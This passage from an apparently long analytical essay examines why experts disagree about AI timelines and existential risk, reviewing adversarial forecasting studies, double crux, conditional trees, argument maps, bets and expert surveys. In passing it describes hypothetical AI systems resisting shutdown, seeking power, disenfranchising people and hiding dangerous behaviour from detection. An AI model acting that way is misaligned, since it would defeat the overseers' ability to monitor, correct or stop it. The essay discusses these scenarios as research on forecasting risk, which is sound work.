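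The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might include important ones that still needed people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Physical skill, which a system would need to gain control of resources, might lag behind cognitive skill. Society might also decide against using powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. These arguments resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Both groups expected very capable machines but disagreed about how soon those machines would gain control.

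The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

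The columns need not add up to 100% because the figures are medians. Over a thousand years, the two groups gave bad outcomes a 40% and a 30% chance, which looks like near agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups differ largely about timing, with the sceptics spreading the risk more evenly over the period. The sceptics still put much more of the risk in the 22nd century (12 percentage points) than in each later century (about 2.4 points).

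Some of the agreement also comes from using a category that counts a world of miserable people under surveillance the same as a world with no people. When the organisers asked about AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was about 0.02%. The medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%, so the groups didn't just disagree about whether a few people would survive.

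### Which claim is the extraordinary one

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to predict anything unusual. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a lifetime. The concerned group thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, given that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

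A participant called Teshi described the difference as "default-success" versus "default-failure". Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of all the events that would have to happen for humanity to die out, while concerned participants did the same for survival. With five independent events at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the answer depends almost entirely on which outcome a person assumes will occur unless something prevents it.

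The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics. They preferred to start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and expected technology and society to change slowly. The concerned participants replied that nothing similar has happened before, so the choice of comparison determines the forecast. Both approaches have some basis, since people have often predicted upheavals from technologies that turned out to matter little, but large changes do sometimes come quickly.

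This helps explain why the question about dangerous capabilities was the best shared crux. Finding those capabilities would replace a theoretical argument with a demonstration, which many sceptics said they wanted. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the evaluators found all three abilities. Years of further progress without such a finding would give the concerned group a reason for relief.

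### How much weight the numbers can bear

The sample was small, with 11 people on each side, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the results can't show how common either view is among experts. Rosenberg and colleagues tested their rankings of the questions by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing repeats. A few of the most informative questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the others was largely noise.

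The conditional forecasts may be the weakest part of the data. Participants answered the question about escalating disasters twice. After thinking for ten minutes, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's initial estimate, perhaps because disasters might also frighten governments into acting. Individual answers after the longer period ranged from 6% to 90%.

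People may also misjudge what will change their forecasts. The concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference, but within the same two months a few of them revised their forecasts substantially because of policy attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30%. If they react as strongly to other events, the cruxes will change their forecasts more than calculated.

Another problem is that two people can imagine different events when they read the same question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that defeats a government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic pictures one that barely meets the question's criteria in a laboratory. They would then report different reactions to a yes answer, even if they would react the same way to any particular event.

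The 2030 deadline limited what the study could find because it covered only about seven of the 77 years up to 2100, and the sceptics placed most of the danger after 2100. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, so large expected changes were impossible for the median sceptic. Several bad signs together might move people much further than any one of them, but the researchers asked only about each event separately.

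### Other adversarial collaborations

People in this kind of project often don't change their minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the behavioural sciences. Philip Tetlock also worked on the AI study. About 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers. None said the results favoured their opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. The true rate of persuasion may be even lower, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project.

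Fifteen of the 22 AI forecasters revised their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error. By that count they changed their minds more often than the scholars did, but the count is misleading because many of the revisions were tiny and some had nothing to do with the other side. The scholars also had the advantage of designing studies together and then seeing the results, whereas the forecasters could mostly only exchange arguments about evidence that both sides already had. Isch and colleagues found that scholars often came away with a better idea of when each theory holds. The AI forecasters have to wait until their questions resolve to learn something equivalent.

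Some of those answers could provide strong evidence about which group predicts AI better in the short term. The concerned group gave the dangerous capabilities a 25% chance of appearing by the end of 2030, and the sceptics gave them 1%. If evaluators report them by then, the likelihood ratio will be 25 to 1 in favour of the concerned group, compared with 2 to 1 in favour of Yudkowsky over Christiano on the Olympiad. If they don't, it will be only 1.3 to 1 in favour of the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much predicting 2030 well should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. The median sceptic estimated that they would still put the chance of catastrophe at only 1% even if evaluators reported the capabilities by the end of 2030.

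## Methods for finding the crux of a forecasting disagreement

The people who argued about AI risk for eight weeks found no shared crux that would narrow the typical gap between them much. Other researchers and teachers have developed more systematic ways to search for cruxes. Some need only two people and an afternoon, while others need a research team or a quantitative model.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux. When one person believes a claim, A, and another denies it, they look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. B should be a claim that would make the first person give up A if they learned it was false, and make the second accept A if they learned it was true. In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether pupils should wear uniforms. Their double crux might be whether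 uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes.

The pair begins by replacing vague terms with something observable. Each person lists their cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. When they find a shared crux, each imagines learning the answer, to check that it would change their mind. They then look for a crux of that crux, and continue until they reach something they can look up or test. This works only if both accept that they might be wrong and assume that the other is arguing in good faith. Sabien writes in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, that the pair has succeeded once both accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts.

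*The Basic Double Crux pattern*, by an instructor who has taught the method for CFAR, describes four moves for a facilitator. The facilitator restates one person's reason to check that they have understood it, then asks whether it is a crux for that person. The facilitator then asks the other person whether they believe it and whether it is a crux for them too.

Suppose Mara gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 and Joel gives it 20%. The facilitator first asks what they mean by AGI, and they settle on AI that can do any job a person can do from home at a computer. They still disagree, mainly because Joel thinks most jobs involve projects that last for months, which AI can't manage. The facilitator asks whether he would expect AGI by 2035 if AI could run six-month projects in most professions by 2031, and he says he probably would. Mara expects AI to manage such projects by then, and says she would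 no longer expect AGI by 2035 if it couldn't. They have found a double crux, but they would have to wait until 2031 for the answer, so they look for the reasons they disagree about it.

Mara points out that AI has been completing longer and longer software tasks. Joel replies that settling an insurance claim takes different skills. The facilitator asks Mara whether it would matter if the progress stayed in software. She says it would, because she assumes that whatever keeps an AI on track through a long programming task will also help it with an insurance claim. Joel thinks AI will have to learn each profession separately. But if practice at software made an AI much better at insurance work it had never practised, he would expect other professions to follow quickly. Mara and Joel began by disagreeing about a date and have reached the disagreement between intelligence realism and pluralism.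 A developer could test their version of it now by training one copy of a model on long software tasks and comparing it in other professions with a copy without that training.

Real conversations often go less well, and the search can end in a claim that only restates the dispute. One participant in the instructor's training sessions had disagreed with someone about whether advertising does more harm than good, and their crux was how bad its harms are. Mara and Joel would have made the same mistake if they had settled on whether AI will have every skill it needs by 2035. A crux can also be a consequence of a belief rather than a reason for it. Someone who expects AGI soon may therefore expect AI companies to make enormous profits. If the profits never came, they would doubt their forecast without knowing which of their original reasons was wrong.

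Some people also refuse to imagine that a deeply held belief is false, which makes it impossible to check for cruxes. The instructor prefers to set aside at least four hours for a real disagreement and spends most of that time dealing with defensiveness and translating one person's way of thinking into the other's.

Forecasts of AGI usually rest on many considerations, so there may be no single crux. CFAR mentions people who each have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Someone who accepts all eight could give up any three and keep their view, so no single one is a crux. Two such people could each refute three of the other's claims and still disagree. CFAR advises them to acknowledge this and continue in whatever way seems best, which is sensible but doesn't give them a method.

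Sabien acknowledges that nobody has formally studied double crux, so the evidence for it is mainly its teachers' experience. A reader of his chapter also objected that the method focuses people on what they already believe. The reader compared one failed attempt to people who know no medicine arguing about a surgeon's technique, searching their own minds for a testable claim when they should have opened a textbook. Forecasters who argue about scaling without looking up the measurements make the same mistake.

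### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 interviews that the Forecasting Research Institute held between May 2022 and October 2023 to find cruxes. Each lasted about an hour, and 21 were with experts on AI or existential risk and three with superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The interviewee then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, often 2030, and would greatly change that probability. The interviewer next asked them to suppose the event had happened and name another by a later date, and then sometimes a third. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

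The result is a tree in which each event changes both the risk and the probability of later events. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10%. The first event is that by 2030 AI systems stop many people from voting or using their money, and the expert gives this a 20% chance. If it happens, the expert gives a 30% chance to the second event, that by 2050 developers have to spend over $5 million to disable a power-seeking AI. Both events resemble ones from the study, but the numbers are invented.

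| What happens | Probability | Risk of extinction if it does | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 6% | 50% | 3.0 points |
| Only the first event | 14% | 10% | 1.4 points |
| Not the first event | 80% | 7% | 5.6 points |

The first event would raise the expert's estimate from 10% to 22%, and both events together would raise it to 50%. But more than half of the total risk comes from futures without the first event, because those futures are much more likely.

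The institute's staff turned events from the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The staff used these judgments to shorten the list, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. For comparison, the same people answered ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. McCaslin and colleagues scored every question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer should remove.

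Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). Among questions with answers due from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

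A question can be nine times as informative as another and still remove little uncertainty. The best of the popular questions would remove only 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best interview question due by 2030, about AI keeping people from voting or using their money, would remove 3.55% on average, but one person who found it very informative raised that average a lot. For every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing from the answer.

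In the comparison, deliberately looking for informative questions worked better than taking popular ones, but this is less surprising than the ratio makes it seem. Forecasting questions become popular because the event interests people, and the sites don't try to choose questions that are informative about extinction. The institute also chose most of its own questions for the comparison because they had done well in the first round, partly with the same eight superforecasters. These eight gave extinction an average chance of 0.25%, and had recently taken part in the long debate with people who were more worried. More worried experts might have ranked the questions differently. The experts rated a question about AI making purchases on its own second among those due by 2030, though the staff had picked it at random from the questions that did badly in the first round.

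McCaslin and colleagues consider cost the method's main limitation, and suggest reducing it by writing only one or two questions per interview. Language models might reduce it further. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small 2023 contest in which people judged possible cruxes without knowing who or what had written them. On average, they rated cruxes from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from people.

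That essay also identifies a problem with giving everyone the same tree, which is that two people may think in different basic concepts, or "primitives". One may treat the competence of institutions as a single factor in every crisis, while the other considers each crisis separately. The first person would then find two questions about different crises redundant, while the second would find them equally necessary. The essay suggests that each person build a tree and make forecasts on the other's.

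### Exchanging inputs in a shared model

When two people accept the same quantitative model, they can each enter their own values, then swap them one at a time to see which swap closes the gap between their forecasts. John Crox did something similar when he put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's model.

Suppose that Mara and Joel accept a simplified version of Cotra's model, in which the time until AGI is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute still needed, divided by the number of increases per year. Mara thinks AGI needs four more increases and expects one a year, so she forecasts AGI in 4 years. Joel thinks it needs 12 and expects one every two years, so he forecasts it in 24. They start with Joel's inputs and replace them with Mara's.

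| Inputs | If they exchange the requirement first | If they exchange the growth rate first |
|---|---|---|
| Both Joel's | 24 years | 24 years |
| One Joel's, one Mara's | 8 years | 12 years |
| Both Mara's | 4 years | 4 years |

If the two forecasters swap requirements first, the requirement accounts for 16 of the 20 years between their forecasts and the growth rate for 4. If they swap growth rates first, the growth rate accounts for 12 years and the requirement for 8. Which input looks like the main crux therefore depends on the order of the swaps. This happens because doubling the growth rate halves the wait, which saves 12 years when the wait is 24 years but only 4 when it is 8.

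One remedy is to try every order and average the results, which attributes 12 years of the gap to the requirement and 8 to the growth rate. Another is to measure the gap as a ratio. Joel's forecast is six times as long as Mara's. His requirement triples the forecast and his growth rate doubles it, in either order. This works here because the model only divides one input by the other.

Exchanging inputs one at a time would not work in a model where one input can hide the effect of another. Suppose that AI transforms office work once both the technology is good enough and firms have reorganised to use it. Mara expects the technology in 2030 and the reorganisation in 2032, while Joel expects them in 2045 and 2050. If Joel adopts only Mara's date for the technology, his forecast stays at 2050, and he might wrongly conclude that they have no important disagreement about technology. But if he adopts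 her date for the firms first, his forecast moves to 2045, and adopting her technology date then moves it another 13 years, to 2032.

The method can't find a disagreement that the model leaves out. For example, Yudkowsky could not have expressed his objection to using the brain to estimate when AGI will arrive through any choice of inputs to Cotra's model. People can also choose inputs that produce the date they already believed in. A pair can guard against this by writing down their inputs before they see the model's results.

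### Argument maps

An argument map shows which claims bear on one another, so that two people can find the first claim on which they disagree. Cottier and Shah (2019) drew a large one in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. Its boxes contain questions such as whether current machine-learning methods will scale to AGI, whether AI's capabilities will jump suddenly, and whether the first AGI will act like a single agent pursuing a goal. Arrows, which mark relevance rather than proof, lead from these questions to possible dangers and to approaches to safety research.

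A map of this kind needs no numbers, and it can show that two people who prefer different research agree about almost everything except one early question. Readers' comments showed its weaknesses. One reader asked why an arrow led from goal-directed AI to people losing out economically. Cottier replied that he hadn't recorded the reason and, a few months later, couldn't be certain what it had been. He had also left out weaker connections to keep the diagram readable, so a missing arrow could mean that two claims were unrelated or only weakly connected. In October 2021 a reader who had started to rebuild the map with probabilities asked whether it still matched anyone's views.

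The map also left out timelines, because Cottier and Shah chose its scope partly by personal interest. A reader suggested that a version with timelines would need a box for the claim that "intelligence is a huge collection of specific things". That claim is close to the assumption Mara and Joel reached, and people who used the original map to discuss dates would not have found it.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) built on this diagram, using a literature review and discussions with experts. It also put the model into software that can take probability estimates, so that people could in principle exchange inputs as well as trace arguments. But the number of estimates grows quickly. A claim that depends on four yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of 16 combinations of answers, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. McCaslin and colleagues asked for estimates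 for all 16 combinations of answers to their four best questions, but only from the superforecasters, because they considered the task so laborious. A map with probabilities therefore has to leave out many connections or assume that they have a simple form.

### Bets and advance statements

To bet, two people must agree on what counts as the event, when it must happen by, and who will judge. Suppose Mara gives a 70% chance that practice at software will make AI much better at other long tasks, and Joel gives it 20%. A ticket that pays $100 if this happens is worth $70 to her and $20 to him. If he sells it to her for $45, each expects to gain $25. Someone who has been exaggerating for effect will be reluctant to trade even at a price that looks good given their stated probability.

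A bet shows what people expect to happen, but not how the result would change their other forecasts. One popular question in the conditional trees study was based on Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor's bet about whether a computer will pass the Turing test. Learning the answer would remove only 0.27% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. So Mara and Joel should also write down the probability they would give to AGI by 2035 after each possible result.

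| | Mara | Joel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| If practice at software carries over | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| If it doesn't | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

These statements turn the double crux from their conversation into numbers, and either result would bring their forecasts much closer together. The numbers also let us check whether each person is consistent. Joel's later forecasts, weighted by the chance he gives each result, should average to his current forecast of 20%, and they do. If he had written that a negative result would leave him at 20% and a positive one would move him to 60%, his current forecast should have been 28%. People often make this mistake when they believe that only a result favoring their opponents could change their minds.

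Advance statements take little effort, and more of them would have made the Olympiad bet easier to interpret. But people writing them can't anticipate every way a result might be ambiguous, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Advance statements also don't help people who can't find an event they disagree about.

### When the answer comes too late

All of these methods can find a real crux that won't be resolved until after people have had to act. Forecasters build their models to fit what has already happened, so rival models usually agree about the past and often about the next few years. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* make rival forecasts, and the one clear test their authors could name may take a decade to give an answer. The most informative question in the conditional trees study was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths without an effective response, and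 its deadline is 2050.

A crux that depends on seeing warning signs may not settle the disagreement, because a dangerous system may not show any. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noted that the most dangerous AI systems would probably be good at avoiding behaviour that gave them away. If so, years without an alarming incident would reassure someone who expects dangerous systems to make visible mistakes, but not someone who expects them to avoid detection.

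Forecasters can look for an earlier sign, as Mara and Joel did when they moved from 2031 to an experiment that a developer could run now, but earlier signs are usually weaker evidence. Suppose one model gives a decisive event in 2035 a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. If the event happens, the odds shift by a factor of 9 towards the first model. If the models give an early sign probabilities of 55% and 45%, seeing it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.22. It would take eleven independent such signs, all favouring the first model, to provide about as much evidence as the event.

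Whether the delay matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on preparations that would avoid $20 billion of harm if AGI arrived by 2035. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%, so Mara and Joel should both support it, and the government doesn't need to know which of them is right. If the preparations would avoid only $2.5 billion of harm, the chance must be above 40%. Mara would then support the spending and Joel would oppose it, and the government would have to choose between their forecasts without knowing the answer to their crux.

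## Other explanations of why experts disagree

Mara and Joel traced their disagreement about a date to different models of intelligence. Other experts may disagree because they understood the question differently, know different research, interpret history differently or work for different employers. A difference like these is a competing explanation if it would make two people disagree even when they share a model of intelligence. It can also affect forecasts by changing which model a person holds, and then the models are still part of the explanation. Several researchers have surveyed many experts or analysed many of their arguments, so there is some evidence for comparing these explanations.

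### Definitions and wording

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI". In their median estimates in 2023, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, 2026).

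The 69-year gap is strange, because a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation also requires firms to deploy the machines, but in their chapter on methods they attribute it to wording. The second explanation is more likely, since the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. No model of intelligence implies such a gap, so wording is a competing explanation of why forecasts differ. Even for a single milestone, estimates differed by 10 to 15 years depending on the phrasing.

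| Source | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | The same | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | The same | 2116 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own, less demanding criteria | About 2033 |
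| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The last row comes from "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", which the institute published in June 2026. Its median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, not 50%, so the date is not directly comparable to the 2023 survey's 2047.

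Experts disagree even when the question is clearly defined. In 2025 the same institute asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. If the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up and counts as AI's work, the first group will have given the correct outcome at least 2.7 times the probability that the second group gave it.

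How much a definition matters also depends on a person's model of intelligence. In the earlier example of a job that needs 100 abilities, if one common factor sets the date for every ability, "AGI" arrives at the same time whether it requires 50 of them or all 100. If the dates are independent, the two thresholds are about ten years apart. Surveys could ask each expert for both dates, and a realist's should be much closer together than a pluralist's.

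### Capability, diffusion and takeoff

Sarma and colleagues sort the remaining disagreements into three cruxes. The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up existing methods. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy once it existed. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level at key tasks.

Language models wrote most of the report. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 worked from the lead researcher's outlines, and the human team checked facts and citations and directed the revisions. The three cruxes are therefore a useful arrangement of existing writing, rather than a finding about what experts believe. Some errors may also have survived. The summary defines "high-level machine intelligence" as outperforming humans at every task, while a later chapter defines it as doing most human professions as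 well as a typical person.

The capability crux is a dispute between models of intelligence. LeCun, Marcus and Gwern were part of this dispute when they disagreed over whether a large enough network learns general rules. Sarma and colleagues add a stronger version of the sceptical view, in which current systems fall short of AGI and also cannot invent the methods that would reach it. This view also gives reason to doubt a fast takeoff, because automated researchers would have the same limits as the systems they were trying to improve. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, if researchers can tell whether the resulting models handle truly new problems.

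The disagreement about diffusion mostly does not depend on what intelligence is. The exception is the AI Futures Project's claim that sufficiently intelligent systems could remove the obstacles to their own use, which is a claim about what intelligence can achieve.

The disagreement about takeoff is only partly about intelligence. Intelligence bears on how far clever researchers can manage without experiments, but not on the supply of chips. Sarma and colleagues describe a position on which a decade or more could separate fully automated AI research from superintelligence. Someone could hold this position and still agree with *AI 2027* about the abilities of language models.

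### Familiarity and outlook

Experts may disagree about AI risk because sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts and their agreement with nine statements, which he had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

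Many of the experts surveyed did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, or knew only the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract incorrectly gives as the share who had heard of it.

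Field found that people who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that its risks were overstated and that people could always turn it off. He calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". The opposite view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", is that advanced systems will develop drives for control and self-preservation, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

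These are clusters of beliefs rather than two separate camps of people. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which belong to opposite clusters.

The evidence that unfamiliarity causes scepticism is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others, but only about 25 people were familiar with it. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they could account for much of the difference. People who already worry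 about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers.

Field ran a small experiment to test the direction of causation. Each participant read one of four short texts: three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and no text had a detectable effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the eight-week experiment barely changed their views either.

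The tool and agent views are partly models of intelligence. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system could have a lot of one without the other. People who expect any sufficiently advanced system to develop drives disagree. Asked whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, only 27% of respondents agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. Safety researchers were thus both more worried and more optimistic about what current methods can achieve, as we would expect if models of intelligence drive forecasts.

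Temperament is a simpler explanation. Geoffrey Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in mood rather than on technical matters, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon were much more confident that they could turn it off than people who never wanted it (averages of 3.4 and 1.8). Their hope may have caused their confidence, or the reverse. If temperament came first, it could be the underlying cause of the disagreement instead of models of intelligence, even if people sincerely defended their views with arguments about intelligence.

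### What podcast guests disagree about

Surveys limit people to statements researchers have chosen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used two language models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, to summarise each guest's views independently, and a third, GPT-4.1, to combine the summaries. The models then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and labelled every premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also filled in unstated premises that an argument needed to make sense.

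To find disagreements, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They used the models to search each pair for claims that could not both be true. They then separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy form one such pair. LeCun argued that people's AI assistants would block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed new technology. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, since it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. At root, they disagreed about whether dangerous abilities would arrive gradually,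 whether people could recover from a failure, and whether the history of countermeasures applies when recovery is impossible.

The same pattern appeared across the debate on existential risk, and a similar one in the debate on jobs. The table compares how often speakers used each kind of premise with how often it was the root of a disagreement. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
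|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Moral disagreement was therefore a small part of the dispute over existential risk. It was a larger part of a third debate, about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be genuine.

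Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate on existential risk as a disagreement about whether AI is designed or emergent. Optimists see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, while pessimists see it as a complex process whose abilities and failures exceed what people can foresee. This summary is less reliable than the percentages because the researchers relied on their own understanding of the debate to match, by hand, the 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic causal stories that the language models listed. Only six chains of reasoning included the story that AI lacks dangerous drives because people designed it. More optimists relied on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, which a person could make whether they thought of AI as designed or emergent.

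Two doctoral students checked the extraction on 30 of the summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. This is reassuring about the extraction, but the students compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and they did not check the later sorting of disagreements into kinds. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs on existential risk, but these came from only 193 conclusions, so one guest's argument could appear in around a hundred pairs. They allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error.

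The finding about values deserves more caution. Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, and the models had to reconstruct them. A model that fills these gaps with the most common value, such as that extinction is bad, will make people seem to agree. Two people who both think extinction is bad can still disagree about whether a 1% risk of it is worth taking for a cure for cancer. The method also cannot detect how much weight a speaker gives to theoretical arguments in general, which seemed important in the eight-week experiment.

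Some causal beliefs are part of a model of intelligence, while others are a separate reason experts disagree. The claim that a designed system lacks drives is about what intelligence involves. LeCun also claims that AI breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, but this is a claim about companies, and he could still believe it if he changed his mind about language models. Koçak and colleagues count both kinds of belief as causal, so we can't tell from their percentages how much of the disagreement comes from models of intelligence.

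### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreement about whether AI will transform society is more philosophical than technical. They contrast transformationalists, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, with skeptics. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-term predictions but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-term predictions.

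In their account, the two sides disagree about three things: whether intelligence is possible outside biology and whether we could recognise it; how far ahead anyone can predict technology; and whether progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate.

People have long extrapolated progress into a singularity, a point at which change becomes too fast to follow. Starting from the growth of coal production, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off, but thinks a steeper curve always takes over. His critic Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole is on an S-curve. Some of Modis's forecasts have also failed. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States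 it has reached about 92%.

Past data can hardly settle experts' disagreement over when growth will level off, because an S-curve stays within 10% of pure exponential growth until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. Up to that point, noisy measurements could not be used to distinguish a ceiling ten times the present level from one ten thousand times the present level. If the quantity doubles every year, growth would level off about ten years later with the higher ceiling.

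Fisher and Severini also cite research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years as ideas become harder to find. This counts against the view that acceleration is a law of history. It does not rule out acceleration in AI, however, because a field can keep up its pace by increasing research effort by about 5.5% a year, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research inputs in AI roughly triple each year.

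The first of the three questions is about intelligence itself, so the essay partly repeats the explanation that experts disagree because they have different models of intelligence. The other two offer a competing explanation, since people who agree about how minds work can disagree about how long a trend will last. But Fisher and Severini overstate what the case for AGI requires. They write that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will continue to progress exponentially, but a forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 needs current trends to last only a few more years. Someone who defines AGI by what it can do also doesn't need to settle whether a machine is "really" intelligent. And because Fisher and Severini analysed published arguments instead of questioning experts, they can't show how many forecasters start from a view of history.

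### Incentives and selection

Each side accuses the other of having something to gain. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that some AI executives warn of danger because regulation would protect them from new competitors. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies making the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending does not independently confirm those forecasts. Companies may also spend heavily because they fear falling behind, even if they are unsure that AGI is near. Fisher and Severini add that this competition could make the forecasts come true.

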